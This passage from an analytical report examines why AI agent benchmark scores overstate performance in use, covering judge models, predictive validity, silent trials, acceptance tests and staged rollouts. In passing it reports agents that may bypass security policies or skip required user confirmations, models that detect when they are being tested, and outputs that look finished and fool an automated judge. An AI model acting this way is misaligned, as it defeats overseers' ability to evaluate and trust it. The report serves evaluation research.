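| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
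| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. Those models may have been better at producing work that looked finished, and the judge could not operate the professional software well enough to check it. The organisation went back to human judges.

A product can also change without a new name. Anthropic says that its safeguards, when triggered, send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A laboratory that chose Fable 5.2 for its science scores could therefore get some answers from an older model. Access can also stop, as it did for a time with Fable 5.

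A buyer can sometimes avoid surprises by staying with an old version, but it then misses the improvement. Or it can repeat the test at every update. At the prices above, many companies could afford the model fees, but the larger expense would be having people judge the results again each time.

### What the reviews of the gap compared

Two reviews from 2026 argue that AI systems generally deliver less than people expect. Lobentanzer's, from February, covers programming, doctors' notes and medical decisions, and concludes that expectations are consistently too high. It includes some of the best trials available, but it doesn't describe a search that would have found successes as readily as failures. The web-server experiment, where AI helped more than its users thought, also goes against the review's conclusion.

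The expectations in the review also come from different sources. In METR's trial they were the programmers' own forecasts, for AI scribes they came from an advertisement, and for Epic's sepsis model they were the maker's accuracy figures. A programmer's wrong forecast needs a different remedy from a seller's broken promise. Several of the systems are not AI agents. The first Epic model, for example, was a formula that produced a risk score.

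One of Lobentanzer's comparisons uses figures for two different cancers. IBM had publicised that its Watson for Oncology software agreed with a panel of doctors in up to 96% of lung cancer cases, while a Korean study of colon cancer patients found 48.9% agreement with the software, or 65.8% by a looser definition. The difference may be partly because the software fell short of IBM's claim, but it may also reflect the disease, the country's treatment rules or the definition of agreement.

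Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) go further in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* and call the gap systematic, based on 28 cases (they give the number as 25 in another passage). They sort the cases by three ways evaluation can fail, so most of them are failures, like the famous stories about Denver and GM. The paper is about generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, but the cases include Epic's sepsis model and COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

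Many of Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases also lack two figures in the same unit. For example, they contrast coding systems' high scores for working code with a finding that nearly 40% of generated solutions had security weaknesses. Both can be true, because a program can work and still be easy to attack. The finding is a good reason to test for security, but subtracting one figure from the other would not measure a shortfall.

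Neither of these reviews does for AI agents what Patel and colleagues did for Epic's models. The stronger evidence comes from the studies that scored the same work twice. METR did this with its maintainers and found a gap of 24 points on old tasks. Cole and colleagues did it with hidden cases and found a gap of 18 points on unusually hard tasks.

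## Tests that predict performance in use

A benchmark can overstate the quality of every agent's work, as METR's code reviewers found, and still be a good guide to which agent will do best in use. To check this, researchers have to test several agents, wait until they are in ordinary use, measure their performance there and compare the two sets of results. They must fix the scores and the scoring rule before they see any field results. Otherwise they can try several versions of the test and report whichever best fits the field results.

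A test can also rank systems correctly but mispredict how well each one will perform. Suppose four agents score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on a test, and then complete 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% of their tasks in use. The correlation between test scores and completion rates is 1, so the test picks the best agent. But a buyer who planned for that agent to complete 90% of its tasks gets 60%. A study of predictive validity should therefore report the average error as well as the correlation.

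### Why the correlation shrinks among good systems

Companies mostly deploy systems that scored well, so field results exist only for a narrow range of scores. Within that range the real differences are small, and everything else that affects field performance matters more. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If r is the correlation among all systems, and u is the spread of scores among deployed systems divided by the spread among all of them, then:

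correlation among deployed systems = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

| Systems that companies deploy | u | Correlation they would observe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Top half by score | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Top fifth | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The table is based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve and that companies choose by score alone. A weak correlation between scores and performance among deployed products doesn't prove that a test is useless, because the test may already have screened out the bad ones. But a test helps least when a buyer is choosing among the three leading agents, which is the situation in the table's bottom row.

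Small samples also make it hard to tell how well a test predicts performance in use. With ten systems, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.2 to 0.86.

### Few direct tests exist

Researchers have rarely compared AI systems' test scores with results in use, and the best attempts each cover only part of the question.

GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions come from a system simpler than an agent, a model that proposes the next edit while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 20 versions of the model on five of the team's own tests with their results in live experiments, where users were assigned at random. No correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of correlations checked. On one test, versions with higher scores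 tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions.

This is also an example of restricted range. The team did more than 200 training runs but put only 24 versions into live experiments, after screening them with tests like these. Each correlation used at most ten versions. The tests may have removed many bad versions, but the live data couldn't show this.

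Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to a proper forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), though they forecast misbehaviour rather than usefulness. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they froze these forecasts before looking at the field data, although they had already changed their method after the model's release.

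Forecast and actual rates correlated strongly across three releases (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well and took much less work. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one.

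*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI code-review tools. It scored each tool against problems that experts had listed in 50 code changes, and also by whether developers on GitHub acted on its comments. The two methods ranked the tools similarly on precision, the share of comments that were useful (a correlation of 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.94). The rankings did not agree when a combined score also counted how many problems a tool found. Developers ignore some valid comments, and experts list problems that developers don't care about. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell such tools.

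A fourth comparison, in *A/B Agent* (2026), found a correlation of 0.67 between an AI judge's scores for proposed business strategies and the results of live experiments. That helps a company choose between proposals, which is a different decision from a buyer's choice of agent.

None of these studies compared a group of agents' scores on a public benchmark with their later results at customers' sites. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), which tests whether robot systems obey rules and recover from faults, acknowledges that it has not been shown to predict performance in real deployments. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by how well their position on one set of tasks predicts their position on another, such as tasks about different equipment or with reworded requests. That would be an improvement, but it still compares one test with another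 rather than with performance in use.

### What benchmarks measure and what they are good for

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a review of ten widely used agent benchmarks. In seven of them, either a trivial agent could pass without the skill being tested, or the grader gave credit for incorrect work. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that nobody has properly assessed whether the grading in several well-known agent benchmarks captures the intended ability. Many grade by a fixed rule, which always gives the same verdict on the same work but can be consistently wrong. For example, a rule that checks only whether a refund was issued would pass an agent that refunded a customer who wasn't entitled to one.

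An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should read agents' logs, since an agent may have bypassed a security policy or skipped a required confirmation from the user.

Models may also behave differently if they can detect that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records into tests and real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every group of conventional tests and mislabelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

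Benchmarks still have advantages. They are cheap to run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a project that made over 21,000 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $2 a run. Every agent faces the same tasks, and the scores are available before anyone signs a contract. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also found that when evaluators used only some of a benchmark's tasks, the agents' rankings were more reliable than their absolute scores.

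Benchmarks also overlap a good deal. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' scores on some benchmarks from their scores on others. For DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, the typical error was 12 points with one known score and 3.7 points with ten. A buyer who already has ten published scores for an agent therefore learns little from an eleventh. Once benchmarks have cut the list from perhaps twenty candidates to three, it is better to spend money on testing those three with the buyer's own work.

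### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases and records its output, but nobody acts on it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted at admission how long patients in the heart departments would stay. Clinicians didn't see the predictions, and the researchers compared them with the actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions.

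Such a trial reveals problems that old, tidied-up data can hide. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists missing data, delays and types of patients that the model can't handle. The trial also shows how well the model works at that particular site and lets the hospital choose its own alarm threshold. For Epic's sepsis model, this threshold differed greatly between hospitals. Local results matter because a model can perform much worse on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of image-reading and similar models in which almost a quarter of the studies reported that performance fell by more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, on such data.

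The main drawback of a silent trial is the time it takes. If 4% of visits involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 2,500 visits to collect 100 cases. *The silent trial* adds that a hospital needs AI expertise, data storage and a clinician who will champion the project. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in method and that no formal guidance exists. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international group is now writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

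Staff never see the output in a silent trial, so it can't show whether they would ignore the output, spend too long checking it or find workarounds. A silent trial would have revealed much of what was wrong with the first sepsis model, but not the extra clicks that delayed urgent drugs in Pittsburgh.

Silent trials are harder with agents because agents have to act. A sepsis model only outputs a number, whereas an agent that handles refunds changes records, and its next step depends on how the records system responds. The buyer has to give it a realistic copy of that system. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding agents, using a second AI model to imitate the responses of the agents' tools. At first, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also use a copy of the code, past responses and read-only access to live services,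 the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

### Acceptance tests on the buyer's own work

An acceptance test is more useful if the buyer, not the seller, chooses the tasks. A company buying an agent can draw tasks at random from its own records, including the busiest weeks, and decide what counts as success before any agent sees the tasks. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) does this for programming, with experts auditing and fixing the acceptance criteria in advance. The company can also mix in work by its own staff and hide from the judges who did what, which shows how strict the judges are.

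Real records contain oddities that a demonstration would leave out. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support agents for an imaginary computer-parts shop, using 150 tasks written by people with customer-support experience. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the shop's database had the name without a space. Several models from 2025 searched, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Another model treated the empty result as suspect and tried other searches.

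Exceptions are rare, so a random sample may contain too few to judge. The buyer can include extra ones and then weight the results. In an invented example, exceptions make up 10% of the work, and the buyer tests 100 routine cases and 100 exceptions. The agent handles 95 of the routine cases and 50 of the exceptions:

expected success = 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%

The plain average of the two groups, 72.5%, would be much too low, and a test with only routine cases would be slightly too high. The buyer can also use the 50% to work out how many staff to keep for difficult cases.

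Peak load needs a separate test. A company can run many copies of an agent at once, so cases usually queue for the people who check its work. Suppose a reviewer can check 22 cases an hour and the agent sends 20. The queueing formula used for Denver's baggage gives an average of about nine cases waiting, and the queue will keep growing whenever the agent sends more than 22 an hour. Replaying the busiest day at its real pace, with the normal number of reviewers, would reveal any such backlog.

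Judging 200 cases at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of staff time. An acceptance test can reveal unsuitable workloads, missing exceptions and, if it covers the whole process, bottlenecks further along. It doesn't account for later changes, so the buyer should keep the cases secret and rerun them after each model update.

### Repeated runs

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through eight runs in a row only 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66).

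In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% by the stricter measure.

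| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries, if errors were independent | Right on all 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |

The models did far better than the independence formula predicts because they tend to fail the same question every time. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly on 97.8% of single tries, and it got all four tries at the same question right 97.5% of the time. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so a buyer learns more from 16 different versions of a task than from 16 runs of one version. The 66% figure is likewise a better estimate for eight different tasks than for eight repeats of one task.

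These results don't give an error rate for ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores are lower than they would be on typical easy questions. People working alone also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original questions right. The models had no tools and gave one reply each, so this was not a test of agents. Misread pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors matter little to a company whose agent handles only text.

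Using a second model as a checker may not remove such errors. In one group of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

### How many runs are enough

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So if a buyer sees no failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. A simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

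highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

| Independent runs, none of which failed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The test runs have to be independent. Running each of 30 tasks ten times gives 300 runs, but if the agent tends to pass or fail a given task every time, they provide little more information than running each task once. The runs must also resemble the work the agent will do.

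Running a test 300 times costs $600 at $2 a run, but $31,500 at $105 a run, which is what a long engineering task cost in OWE-Bench. Testing for very rare errors is usually impractical. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. To guard against rare but ruinous mistakes, a company is safer limiting what the agent can do, for instance by capping the refunds it can approve alone.

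### Hidden tasks from new sites

Hidden tasks from a new site are a form of external validation. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used such tasks to test agents that maintain industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on 11 tasks while they worked. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about other kinds of equipment.

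| | Planning the work | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average score on the first tasks | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average score on the hidden tasks | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The first score predicted the ranking in planning fairly well, though it was 11 points too high. It did not predict how well teams carried out the work, where the leader fell from 73% to 45% and two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

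The second result is weaker evidence against public scores than it looks. With 11 tasks, each task is worth about nine points. If an agent's true success rate is 55%, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 15 points. The organisers would have needed about 100 tasks to bring that down to 5 points. Also, all the teams had to use the same AI model and could change only part of the program, so the real differences between entries were probably small.

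Hidden tasks also become less useful over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a benchmark becomes less informative as models master its easier tasks and as tasks leak into training data, and that few experts can write hard new ones. They recommend keeping the tasks secret while publishing how the evaluators choose and score them. A buyer with several branches can do something similar at little cost by letting the seller adjust the agent at two branches and then testing it at a third. The test will show how much staff time the agent needs only if the buyer measures that too.

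### Staged rollout

A company that plans to introduce an agent gradually can draw lots to decide which teams get it first and compare them with those still waiting, as in the Wisconsin trial of AI scribes. The company should measure the final outcome, such as how many customer problems stay solved for 30 days. It should also count everyone's time, including the time people spend checking the agent's work, fixing its mistakes and keeping it running.

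Developers of customer-service agents often split customers instead of teams. *CARE* (2026) describes a method in which a new version handles part of the live traffic and the old one handles the rest, and the developers compare user satisfaction and how often each version hands a customer to a person. This gives quick results, but if the same staff deal with both groups, extra work from the new version slows service for everyone and the comparison doesn't show it. Assigning whole teams instead of individual customers avoids this problem and also stops people from withholding tasks, which developers did in METR's later trial.

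A live trial tests the whole product in use, and the product's design can matter as much as the model. When Gong and colleagues put their final model into the existing editor, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than before. They dismissed 10% fewer when the same model ran in a revised editor that, among other changes, stopped showing suggestions users had already ignored. Both results were only just significant before the researchers corrected for the number of measures, but testing the model alone could not have revealed either.

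The number of cases depends on how much they vary. For the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the rule of thumb is:

cases in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

If handling times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the company wants to detect a difference of 2 minutes, it needs about 400 cases in each group. To detect a 1-minute difference, it needs about 1,600. If it assigns whole teams to each group instead of individual cases, it needs more, because cases handled by the same team tend to resemble each other.

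A staged rollout catches more causes of underperformance than any other test here, but it comes late, takes months and exposes real customers to mistakes. Medical AI rarely gets that far. Of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

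Even a good rollout can end too soon to show slow effects, such as staff losing skills. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what people can do without the AI after using it for some time. A company could do this by occasionally giving staff a few cases to handle without the AI.

### Correcting for past shortfalls

A buyer can use records of earlier purchases to adjust the next vendor's claim. In an invented example, five earlier agents fell short of their test scores by 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 points. The average shortfall is 20 points, so a test score of 85% suggests about 65% in use. But because there are only five cases and they differ so much, the 95% prediction interval for the next shortfall is wide, from about −4 to 44 points.

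RAND's equation for process plants did better than a plain average because it used features that planners knew before construction. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent for AI agents. The following variables are a proposal, and they still need testing:

- the share of the buyer's tasks that are of a kind missing from the test
- the number of connections to other software that nobody has used with this agent before
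- the share of the necessary information that exists in writing where the agent can read it
- the share of cases that staff already treat as exceptions
- the number of times the model has changed since the test

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for the first. It analysed 7,156 code changes by five agents and found that acceptance rates differed by 29 percentage points between types of task. The second is the closest equivalent to RAND's new steps.

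Even RAND's 43 plants were a small sample for an equation with four variables. A company with ten past purchases could fit one variable at most, so several buyers would have to pool their records. They would also have to use the equation to forecast the results of new purchases before seeing them, and refit it as models change.

### One purchase, from benchmark score to forecast

The figures in this example are invented. A company's staff answer 10,000 queries from suppliers each month and spend 12 minutes on each, or 2,000 hours in total. A seller offers an agent that scored 88% on a benchmark of similar queries and costs $2 a query. If the agent eliminated all the work on 88% of the queries, it would save 1,760 hours a month.

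The company first runs an acceptance test on its own past queries. Routine queries are 85% of the work, and the agent handles 90% of them. It handles half of the exceptions, so its overall success rate is 84%. The company then runs a silent trial with 400 live queries on a copy of its system. The success rate falls to 78%, mostly because some supplier records are out of date.

Next it counts staff time. In the acceptance test, checking an answer took 3 minutes. Wrong answers make up 22% of the total. The checkers catch most of them (20% of all answers), and each one caught takes 14 minutes to undo and redo. They miss the other 2%, and each of those takes an hour of staff time later.

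staff minutes per query = 3 + 0.20 × 14 + 0.02 × 60 = 7

The agent therefore saves 5 minutes a query, or 833 hours a month.

| Basis of the forecast | Success rate | Hours saved a month |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, no checking | 88% | 1,760 |
| Acceptance test, no checking | 84% | 1,680 |
| Silent trial, no checking | 78% | 1,560 |
| Silent trial, with checking and repairs | 78% | 833 |

The lower success rate removes 200 hours from the seller's figure, and checking and repairs remove another 727. If an hour of staff time costs $40, the remaining saving is worth about $33,300 a month. After the agent's fee of $20,000, the company gains about $13,300, compared with $50,400 if the benchmark had been a good forecast.

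With 400 queries in the silent trial, the true success rate is probably between 74% and 82%, which puts the monthly gain between about $8,500 and $18,200. Checking time affects the gain more. If checking takes 5 minutes instead of 3, the agent saves only 3 minutes a query, and the gain disappears. Staff who know that someone is timing them may check faster than usual, so the 3-minute checking time could easily be too low.

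The company therefore writes down its forecast of 5 minutes saved and gives the agent to half of its teams, chosen at random. It needs well over 400 queries in each group to distinguish a saving of 5 minutes from the break-even saving of 3. With 10,000 queries a month, it could have enough within weeks, though it should start counting only after the teams have got used to the agent.
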